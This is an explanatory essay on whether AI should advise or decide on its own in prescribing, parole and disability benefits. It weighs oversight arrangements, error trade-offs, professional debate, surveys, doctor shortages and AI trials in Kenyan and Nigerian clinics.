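# When AI may decide without a human: health care, courts and public services

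## What it means to let an AI decide

Hospitals, courts and public agencies make front-line decisions, which are decisions about one person's treatment, case, benefit or liberty, made where the service deals with that person. They decide, for example, whether a patient gets a drug, a prisoner goes home or a family receives a benefit. Traditionally a doctor, judge or caseworker makes these decisions, but artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part or all of that work. In decision support, the AI advises and a human decides. In an autonomous decision, the AI's output takes effect without a human approving that case first. Regulators, health ministries, court services and benefits agencies have to choose between the two, and the choice is less clear-cut than these definitions make it look.

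AI systems in late 2026 can do more than the chatbots of 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of publicly available models, the abilities useful for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The same tests showed that models are weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes that study as a controlled simulation.

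### One prescription, four arrangements

A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for several years has nearly run out and asks for more. The right answer is usually yes, but sometimes it is no because her kidneys have begun to fail, her blood pressure is now too low on that dose, or she is pregnant and the drug may harm the fetus.

In the oldest arrangement, a doctor handles a renewal request alone. If she opens the full medical record, she may find information that a pharmacy's record of the drugs a patient collected does not reliably include. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists creatinine (a blood measure of how well the kidneys work), the trend in blood pressure, a new diagnosis of kidney disease and a recent pregnancy. The doctor can stop an error until she signs. After that, the pharmacist, the patient who feels faint when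 she stands up, or whoever sees her at the next appointment has to catch it. The Utah office notes that clinicians frequently approve renewals from a queue, with limited attention to recent test results, though it concedes that precise national figures on this are scarce.

In decision support, a program reads the record and puts a recommendation on the doctor's screen, such as "do not renew, kidney function has fallen since March". The doctor can still stop an error before she signs, whether it is hers or the program's. The program may catch a creatinine result that she would have missed on a busy afternoon. It may also miss the result, and then an all-clear on the screen gives her a reason not to check.

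The AI can also do the work first. It questions the patient, goes through whatever data it has and writes the renewal, which then waits for a doctor's approval. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that a human must approve each case before the decision takes effect. If the doctor replaces the AI's output with a different decision, that is an override. Her last chance to stop an error still comes before the renewal reaches the pharmacy, but she is now checking an existing answer for mistakes instead of working out what to do, perhaps with ninety more cases waiting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the caseload grows.

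In the last arrangement, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review a sample afterwards. This is called having a human on the loop, which means the AI decides while humans monitor it and can step in or check samples later. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong, and doctors review a random tenth of them. On average they will see two of the twenty errors, quite possibly after those patients have started on the tablets. They can phone those two patients, but the other eighteen depend on a pharmacist noticing the error, on their own symptoms revealing it, or on luck. The sample also provides a rough estimate, based on only two errors, of how often the AI goes wrong, and a chance to fix the problem before the next thousand requests.

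Under this last arrangement, a doctor sees a difficult case in time only if the AI refers it to a human instead of deciding it. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes one such referral, in which the software turned down a reporter's refill request and sent the reporter to a video visit with a doctor. Referral works only if the AI recognizes which cases are difficult. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the overseeing doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at solving hard diagnostic problems. If they are right, the cases that most need a doctor's review are the ones the AI did not refer, which is a good reason to draw the sample from those.

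A service can also move from one arrangement to another. Fortune (2026) reported that in a Utah pilot, doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug category, then a random 10% of later ones. The pilot is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited exemption that lets a company test a product that existing rules would forbid or don't clearly permit.

### What "a human is involved" can mean

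An official could truthfully say that a human is involved in all four arrangements. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of the human in the loop, which requires only human input "at some level", and calls it so vague that it is practically meaningless.

A sharper test is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) build their account on this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. If no decision is made, the human is a gate, and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the human is a switch, and is on the loop. A very small change in a procedure can move a person from one role to the other. When software renews a prescription only after a doctor agrees, the doctor is a gate. If the software is changed to renew it unless the doctor objects within an hour, the doctor becomes a switch. The doctor may still use the same screen, but the prescription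 is now renewed even if the doctor is away for that hour.

The timing of human review matters as much. Someone who watches decisions as they happen can still stop a mistake before it harms the patient, while someone who reads the logs at the end of the week can only change what happens to later patients. Baum and Laux also include the role of setting limits in advance, for instance by deciding which drugs the AI may renew. The person who sets these limits may never see a case but may still prevent more harm than the person who reads the logs.

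Requiring human approval does not guarantee oversight. A doctor who clicks "approve" without reading is still causally necessary to the decision, but Baum and Laux deny that she is overseeing it. They argue that well-prepared monitoring can protect people better than this kind of approval. The word "autonomous" is also used loosely. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, study or use medical AI in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that products sold as acting independently in fact worked under a clinician's supervision.

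Under a right of appeal, a human reviews the AI's decision only if the person affected asks. Appeals are therefore poor at catching wrongful approvals. If the AI wrongly refuses to renew a patient's prescription, she knows she has no tablets and can complain. But if it renews a prescription it should have refused, she has what she asked for and no reason to complain, at least until she falls ill.

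### Errors, and what to compare them with

A decision-maker can wrongly grant a request or wrongly refuse one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is occurring. Sensitivity and specificity separate the two. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For the renewal, the "condition" is any good reason not to renew.

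Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a drug, and 50 of them have a reason not to take it. The AI flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the other 950, so its specificity is also 90%. Five patients therefore get a drug they should not have, and 95 are wrongly refused. Because the AI flagged 140 people in all, about two thirds of its refusals are wrong. If flagged patients were referred to a doctor instead, those 95 would take up some of the doctor's time but would not lose their medicine. A more cautious setting would catch more of the 50 but also turn away more of the 950. Statistics alone cannot determine the right setting, because it depends on how bad each mistake is for the patient.

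*From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI that sorts cases by urgency when clinicians monitor patients remotely. The AI caught 97.5% of emergencies, while six clinicians taken together caught 60.0%. It rated cases as more urgent than they were 18.9% of the time, a lower rate than two of the six clinicians had.

A human reviewer adds a kind of error that neither measure captures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgment should have led one to reject it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a way to measure this bias by recording a person's own answer, then showing them a wrong answer from the machine and counting how often they abandon a correct judgment. Reluctance to make an effort seems to play a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's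 labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that lets a doctor approve with one click but requires a written reason for an override may well have the same effect. Researchers disagree over how often a reviewer improves on the AI. In the randomized trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

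These figures can't show whether to use the AI until they are compared with what the person would actually receive without it, which may be a specialist, a less trained worker, a long wait or nothing. It is easy to pick a comparator that favors one's own view. A critic of automated prescription renewals will compare the AI with a careful doctor who has the whole record open. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares it with hurried staff working through a queue, and with a pharmacist, who may already give an emergency refill under state rules without hearing from the prescriber. The office admits that the comparison with a pharmacist favors the AI somewhat, because the pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember her. Physician density, the number of doctors per 1,000 people, is a first clue to the right comparator in a given place. Where it is very low,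 there may be no careful doctor to compare the AI with, and no doctor available to approve its work.

### A clinic, a court and a benefits office

The prescription is the example for health care. The example for the courts is a judge who has a computed score of a prisoner's risk of reoffending and decides whether to grant parole. For public services, it is an official who decides whether a claimant qualifies for disability benefit. An AI could advise on all three decisions or make them, under any of the arrangements above. The decisions differ in ways that affect which arrangement is tolerable.

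The first of these is whether anyone can undo a mistake. A bad prescription renewal often leaves time to correct the dose when the patient comes back for a blood test. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient care, where follow-up allows a change of course, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. A court can release a prisoner it should have released last year, but the prisoner has still lost that year. A benefits agency can pay what it owes with interest, but this helps less if the claimant has already lost her home.

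It also matters whether the right answer ever becomes known, because nobody can count errors without it. A later blood test may show that the renewal was a mistake. In parole, people can learn that a released man was arrested again, but not what a man kept in prison would have done outside. Even a correct forecast does not guarantee a correct decision, because the judge also has to weigh legal reasons and the particulars of the case. In a benefits office, a second official can often rework the claim from the file and the written rules, but two honest officials may disagree when a rule depends on whether someone is "able to work". Reviewers in medicine disagree too, more than outsiders might expect. In *From Days to Minutes*, the share of cases called an emergency ranged from 0.8% to 16.0%, depending on the reviewer.

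Finally, the state uses coercive power in some of these decisions. A patient who distrusts the AI can ask for a doctor, if there is one, or decline the tablets. A prisoner cannot refuse the decision or choose another court, and guards will enforce the result. A disability claimant is somewhere in between, since nobody locks her up but she has no other agency to apply to, and the one that turns her down may also have the power to demand back what it has already paid.

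## The reasons for and against delegating the decision

In August 2026 American doctors argued in public over whether AI should advise them or take over some of their decisions. The medical journal *JAMA* had just published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, who runs an online primary care company; and his father Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They write that AI already equals or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: questioning the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. More unusually, they argue that once AI alone is consistently better at a task than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects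 the AI will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Even careful doctors could make an AI's decisions worse by reviewing them. Suppose an AI gets 10 cases in 10,000 wrong, and the reviewing doctor catches five of them. If she also overrules one in a thousand of the correct answers, she adds about ten errors, and fifteen patients get a wrong decision instead of ten. If the AI gets 1,000 cases wrong, the same doctor removes 500 errors and adds nine. Review therefore helps a great deal when the AI is mediocre but can do harm when it is excellent. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists two reasons Emanuel and his co-authors give for expecting harm: people tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and doctors who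 rely on AI may lose their skills.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, took the other side that week in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors, including human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that doctors "have to be in the loop", but the framework doesn't go that far. It isn't meant to preserve every task doctors perform today, and it leaves open which ones technology could safely support, so a health ministry couldn't tell from it whether a doctor must approve every prescription renewal.

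The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal medicine, is firmer. It wants AI "limited to a supportive role" in clinical decisions (ACP, 2024), and its August 2026 ethics paper takes the same stance, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) gives the college's reasons. It accepts that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but says the doctor's training and observations should stay central because incomplete or faulty data can lead an AI, and then the doctor, to a dangerous mistake.

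Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a position somewhere in between. By Emanuel and colleagues' account, his book *A Giant Leap* puts AI-aided doctors in the top tier and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he compared AI-only care to flying coach and described it as safe, generally effective, perhaps convenient, and not very personal. He said people who could afford human care would pay for it, but might get "no greater clinical outcomes" for the money. If so, they would mostly be paying for attention, and Wachter and Emanuel disagree less than it first appears. Axios reports that the two, writing with Alon Bergman, have proposed licensing clinical AI somewhat as doctors are licensed now.

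Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. *Curai's Medical Advisory Board* (Amatriain, 2021) named Wachter as one of the company's advisers. Emanuel became a venture partner at a health care investment fund, Oak HC/FT (2016). The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* still gives him that title, but Zonebourse's *Ezekiel J. Emanuel* lists the role as ending in 2023. The AMA and the ACP represent people whose work AI might take, and the ACP (2026) counts 163,000 members. In May 2026 the AMA held a session with the Digital Medicine Society (2026) to define doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities", which assumes that such responsibilities exist. The oncologist Vinay Prasad says that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good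 reason to check the evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

### Arguments that depend on how well the AI performs

The argument from accuracy succeeds only if the AI does better than doctors with real patients and those patients end up healthier. Medical Economics notes that Emanuel and his co-authors admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that doctors did as well as the AI or better in a few recent studies. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" because of the reliance on simulated cases. Emanuel replies that the lack of rules on liability, payment and regulation is holding back the trials that would settle the matter. His point is fair, but it supports supervised trials more than general release. The studies may also underrate current AI, because most did not test reasoning models,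 which began to come out in late 2024.

Ranji raises a different doubt in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals spent decades improving whatever they could measure, and learned that higher scores on those measures do not always mean healthier patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it is not evidence against AI working alone, but it does show why a high score for diagnosis is not enough.

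The accuracy argument also applies to benefits claims with clear rules, where an agency can count its mistakes, but it applies poorly to parole because many mistakes there are never discovered.

Access to care is the best reason to delegate a decision to AI when patients would otherwise get no care. Wachter responds to the complaint that AI would create a two-tier system by saying that the United States already has one, in which people without good insurance often can't see a primary care doctor and end up in the emergency room. Access justifies an autonomous decision only if the AI reaches people who would otherwise go without care and someone is available to take the difficult cases it refers. A stopgap could also become an excuse never to hire the doctors, which critics call a double standard when the patients live in poor countries.

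Speed is a reason to delegate when delay does harm. In one trial that Emanuel and colleagues rely on, diabetic patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under ordinary care. The argument from cost depends on somebody passing the savings on. Wachter told Tradeoffs that when AI tools write up a doctor's notes, a hospital would probably keep the money or add another patient to the day's list. Autonomous care could cut costs more. His example is a human psychiatrist at $300 an hour and an AI one at $20 a month, though these prices don't show whether the AI is good enough.

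Delay also harms people outside medicine. A prisoner who should be released spends another month inside, or a claimant falls behind on her rent. But the state decides how many judges and caseworkers it employs, and it can train a caseworker much faster than a doctor. A long wait for benefits is therefore weaker evidence than a long wait for a doctor that only a machine can clear the queue. A faster decision also helps a claimant mainly when it approves her claim. A quick refusal lets her appeal sooner but otherwise mostly helps the agency.

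Human decisions also vary with who makes them. The clinicians in *From Days to Minutes* disagreed widely over how many cases were emergencies, so a patient's treatment could depend on who was on duty. A single AI system could remove much of that variation if it gave the same answer whenever the facts were the same. Language models don't always do this, and Medical Economics mentions tests in which they remained unpredictable. The file must also contain every difference that should count, or the AI will treat people the same when they are alike only on paper. Consistency matters even more in courts and benefits offices than in clinics, because people are legally entitled to equal treatment, whereas two doctors may reasonably choose different drugs. But a consistent system can still give wrong answers, for example by wrongly refusing every claimant with epilepsy.

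A single system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, and their mistakes are independent of one another. If everyone they wrongly refuse applies again to a different official, about one valid claimant in 400 is refused twice. Now suppose one equally accurate AI handles both applications and misreads the same form in the same way each time. It refuses the same people again, so one valid claimant in 20 is refused twice, which is twenty times as many as with the officials.

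Real officials and doctors do share some blind spots, so the contrast is usually less stark. Wachter cites a study from Atlanta in which white emergency patients got more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. An AI that learned from such records could spread the bias much further, but Wachter would still bet on AI to find and reduce bias better than people can. An agency can fix one program far more easily than it can change the habits of a thousand officials. But someone has to be looking for the pattern, and a person who asks for a second look must get it from something other than the same AI. Greater accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove the need for that independent check.

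The last objection of this kind is that some facts never reach the machine. The neurologist Lee Schwamm says in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that a chatbot depends on the data it is given and "has no way to extract that information itself". A reader commenting on Prasad's essay argues that when an AI beats doctors in a study, a human expert has usually assembled and checked the case beforehand. Real records are messier, and the commenter had seen one that showed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. If the study's case is already clean, a reviewing doctor has no false facts to catch, which could partly explain why doctors seem to add so little.

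Emanuel and his co-authors can answer that AI is now good at questioning patients, but much of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. The objection would fail if an AI did equally well with unedited records and real patients. The test is harder outside medicine. A parole board may learn only at a hearing that a prisoner's sister has offered him a room. A disability claimant may fill in the form on a good day and not think to describe the bad ones.

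### Arguments that better performance leaves standing

Even an AI that is wrong once in a thousand cases leaves that one person wanting to know who will answer for it. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two academic physicians, build their case for human doctors on this, as Barney (2026) reports in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should run, they argue, and good doctors often depart from the textbook answer. Someone then has to answer for the departure. A doctor who will see the patient again has a stake in the result, and an AI has nothing to lose. (Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google. Both, of course, are doctors.)

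Parsons and Rodman hold that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision, which weakens the case for many human-in-the-loop rules. A doctor who approves ninety renewals in an hour hardly meets this condition. She adds no judgment to the decisions, but a patient may still sue her. Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law whom Wachter quotes in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), asks whether that is fair to a doctor who has seen the AI be right twenty times in a row.

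Accountability requires a human to decide every case only if it is also true that nobody else could answer for the AI. A company can pay compensation, an agency can explain and reverse a refusal, and a licensing body of the kind Wachter and Emanuel want could presumably withdraw an unsafe system. None of these gives the patient a doctor with a personal stake in her recovery. This matters less in a benefits office, because claimants seldom have a continuing relationship with the official who decides. A named official who can explain and change decisions might provide enough accountability there without approving each claim first. Judges are different, because a large part of their job is to give reasons for taking away someone's liberty and to put their names to those reasons.

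People will still want to be heard by a person even as AI improves. Schwamm thinks a patient with a serious disease needs someone to look them in the eye and say whether they have ten years or six months. Prasad agrees but doubts that this takes a specialist. He guesses that long talks about the end of life fill perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and suggests that a nurse chosen for her bedside manner might do them as well or better. Few patients want a conversation about a routine tablet. When patients do want to talk, one person can often listen while the AI, or someone else, works out the treatment.

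In court it is much harder to separate listening from deciding. A prisoner who speaks to a sympathetic clerk has not had a hearing if the clerk can't affect the outcome, and this is part of what people mean when they claim a right to a human judge. A disability claimant may feel the same when her case depends on how much pain she is in. She has less reason to mind when an office checks her date of birth against the pension age. So the argument succeeds where a person has something to say that could change the decision and the listener has the power to change it.

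Legitimacy is a problem mainly when the state decides. People obey rulings they dislike partly because an official made them under a law that voters and courts can change. On the strictest view, no machine can have an official's authority, however accurate it is. But that view would also rule out much ordinary administration, since public bodies have long used fixed formulas to calculate taxes and pensions. In those cases, the authority comes from the legislators who chose the formula.

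The objection is much stronger when the law leaves a question open. If a statute gives benefits to people who are not "able to work", someone has to decide what that means for a woman who can sit for two hours but not for eight. When an AI decides this by finding patterns in old files, no legislator or official has chosen the standard she has to meet. Publishing the standard would make the AI's decisions easier to challenge, but someone with legal authority would still have to adopt it.

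Most medical decisions don't raise this difficulty, but an insurer's decision about what to pay for comes close, because a patient can't easily take the request elsewhere. In June 2026 the AMA opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review of coverage. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a refusal, which would be just as reasonable to ask of a benefits agency.

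### What patients, the public and doctors accept

Americans have become more wary of AI in their care. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 adults, in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. SSRS, which ran the poll in January 2026, reports that the share who think AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. AI as "part of" someone's care might mean a program that takes notes or one that prescribes, so the poll is weak evidence of what people think about autonomous decisions.

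Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey that asked US adults how much say they think they have over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care. Of those surveyed, 53% answered not too much or none, and 63% would like more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. People who want more say may still accept AI, and a clinic could partly meet that wish by offering a human to anyone who asks. Some people already rely on AI more than the wary answers suggest. Gallup found that 14% of those who had recently used AI for health information had skipped a visit to a provider because of it.

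Doctors seem almost unanimously opposed to letting AI make clinical decisions alone, at least in their survey answers. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, in which nobody said AI should manage routine clinical decisions independently, without physician oversight, and 99% wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This appears to be the poll of 116 US clinicians that Sermo ran on July 30, 2026. Even in a perfectly random sample of that size, a count of zero would be compatible with about 3% of all doctors holding the view. The wording is a bigger problem than the sample size, because "without physician oversight" also excludes a human on the loop. A doctor who would happily let AI renew prescriptions, as long as a doctor checked a sample afterwards, had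 no reason to say yes.

The AMA's own survey is much larger, covering 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The doctors were asked which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporate into their practice. News reports say that 81% of doctors use AI, but the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* gives that figure the looser label "any awareness or use". eMarketer reports that only 17% use it to help with diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half strongly oppose patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a doctor. Doctors most want clear rules on liability from regulators, according to HIT Consultant, so they share the concern about who answers for a mistake.

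None of these figures comes from asking people to choose between an AI today and a doctor in three weeks, or between an AI and nobody. They also come from one country and concern health care, so a court service or benefits agency would have to ask its own users and tell them what they would get without the AI. Acceptance could fall quickly after a bad case. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human a little more readily than one caused by a machine. If he is right, a hospital could lose its patients' trust over deaths caused by an AI, even if its doctors had caused more.

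## Finding out what people get without the AI: the effect of doctor shortages

An AI that treats four in five patients correctly would be worse than a good doctor but much better than no care, and the care patients would get without it varies enormously between countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) gives similar worldwide estimates for 2023, with 3.65 in high-income countries and 0.38 in the least developed group. There are also large differences within Africa. *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region* reports about 0.24 health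 workers per 1,000 people in Niger and 24 in Seychelles, counting nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists as well as doctors.

Where doctors are this scarce, patients who get care mostly get it from other health workers. In the African Region of the World Health Organization (WHO), doctors were 7.2% of health workers in 2022, while a third were nurses and a sixth were community health workers, according to *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden*. In Kenya, clinical officers provide most primary care. They have three years of academic training and a supervised year as interns (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In rural Nigeria, the main provider may be a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma in prevention, basic treatment and referral.

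This care is often poor. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that the region's health workers diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so only about one patient in four gets both. Agweyu and colleagues report that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Without an AI, patients may still see a health worker, though one with little training and no senior colleague to ask, so a ministry that assumes they would get no care will often be wrong.

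Clinic records leave out people who never came, so a ministry could also ask a sample of households what they did the last time someone was ill, and count those who went to a drug seller or stayed at home. It would still have to check how good the care was and how many patients reached the hospital after a clinic sent them there.

### Weighing reach against accuracy

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a district fall ill. The district's doctors can see 200 of them and treat 180 correctly. An AI reaches 900 and treats 720 correctly. It is less accurate than the doctors, at 80% against 90%, but it treats four times as many people correctly. It also makes nine times as many mistakes, 180 instead of 20.

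Whether the district should accept those mistakes depends on how bad they are. Suppose a correct decision does *b* units of good and a wrong one does *h* units of harm, both compared with getting no care. The doctors' net benefit is then 180*b* − 20*h*, and the AI's is 720*b* − 180*h*. The AI does better when 540*b* is more than 160*h*, so a wrong decision must do less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

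If the patients have skin rashes and the most likely mistake is a useless cream, *h* is small and the district is much better off with the AI. If the AI is choosing doses of a drug that can kill, one wrong decision may do more harm than ten right ones do good, and the district is then better off with the doctors alone, even though 800 people get nothing. A missed diagnosis may do little harm on this measure, because the patient would have gone undiagnosed anyway, but it does a lot of harm if false reassurance stops her from travelling to a hospital.

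The district could also use both the AI and the doctors. The AI could see everyone it can reach, treat the easier 700 patients and refer the hardest 200 to the doctors. Suppose the AI would have made 100 of its 180 mistakes on those 200, and the doctors, who now see only difficult cases, get 160 of the 200 right.

| Arrangement | Treated correctly | Treated wrongly | No care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 180 | 20 | 800 |
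| AI alone | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| AI refers the hardest 200 to the doctors | 780 | 120 | 100 |

Referral is better than the AI alone whatever the values of *b* and *h*, because more patients get the right treatment and fewer get the wrong one. It is also better than the doctors alone as long as *h* is below 6*b*. But much of this advantage depends on the AI's ability to tell which cases are hard, which Goodman and Morgan doubt. If the AI referred 200 patients at random and the doctors treated 180 of them correctly, 740 patients in total would get the right treatment and 160 the wrong one, and the limit on *h* would fall from 6*b* to 4*b*.

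So far the example has assumed that people the doctors can't see get no care. Suppose instead that local health workers see 700 of them and treat 85% correctly. Together with the doctors, they get 775 patients right and 125 wrong, so the AI alone is worse on both counts. If the health workers are right only a quarter of the time, roughly as the WHO figures suggest, the totals become 355 right and 545 wrong, and the same AI is better on both counts.

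### What AI advice did for health workers

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited for its improved documentation took place at 16 private clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officer's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officer could ignore its advice. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the AI, then decided whose treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate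 prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with a sizable benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

The raw figures lean against the AI and the adjusted ones lean towards it, probably because the trial randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most of the AI group worked, the AI will look worse in the raw figures than it is.

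An AI can reduce treatment failures at every clinic and still have more failures in its group overall, if it is used more at clinics with harder cases. Suppose it cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% of treatments at one and from 1% to 0.75% at the other, which has easier patients. If 1,600 of the 2,000 AI patients but only 400 of the 2,000 others attend the first clinic, the AI group has 51 failures and the other group has 32. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic, and the Kenyan analysis also allowed for differences between individual officers. Its adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though still rough because there were fewer than 200 failures in all.

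Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

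The officers' notes did improve. When the panel reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the AI had 74% higher odds of having recorded an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of having recorded an appropriate treatment plan. But they were no better at choosing when to give antibiotics or at diagnosing high blood pressure. The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

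The panel also examined 1,000 visits in which the AI had shown a red alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in only 284. These ratings give some reason to let the AI decide, but the panel may have underrated the officers because it was judging from written records. An officer may have had a good reason to ignore an alert but not typed it, for example that the child looked much better than you would expect from the numbers.

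The AI's advice could also do harm when officers accepted it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool at the same clinics. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records, and clinicians had adopted 67 of these at least partly. But in 118 records, the AI's advice had removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. The reviewers found no patient harmed by the advice.

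*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes meant better care at two private clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano. A community health extension worker questioned and examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read the AI's comments and then wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then saw the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment and graded both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 patients, but because of an early labeling error, the grading was properly blind for only 491 of them.

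The health workers said after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors noticed little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed, but they included more tests that were useless. Laboratory results were also mixed. The AI's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 anemia tests, only one of which was positive.

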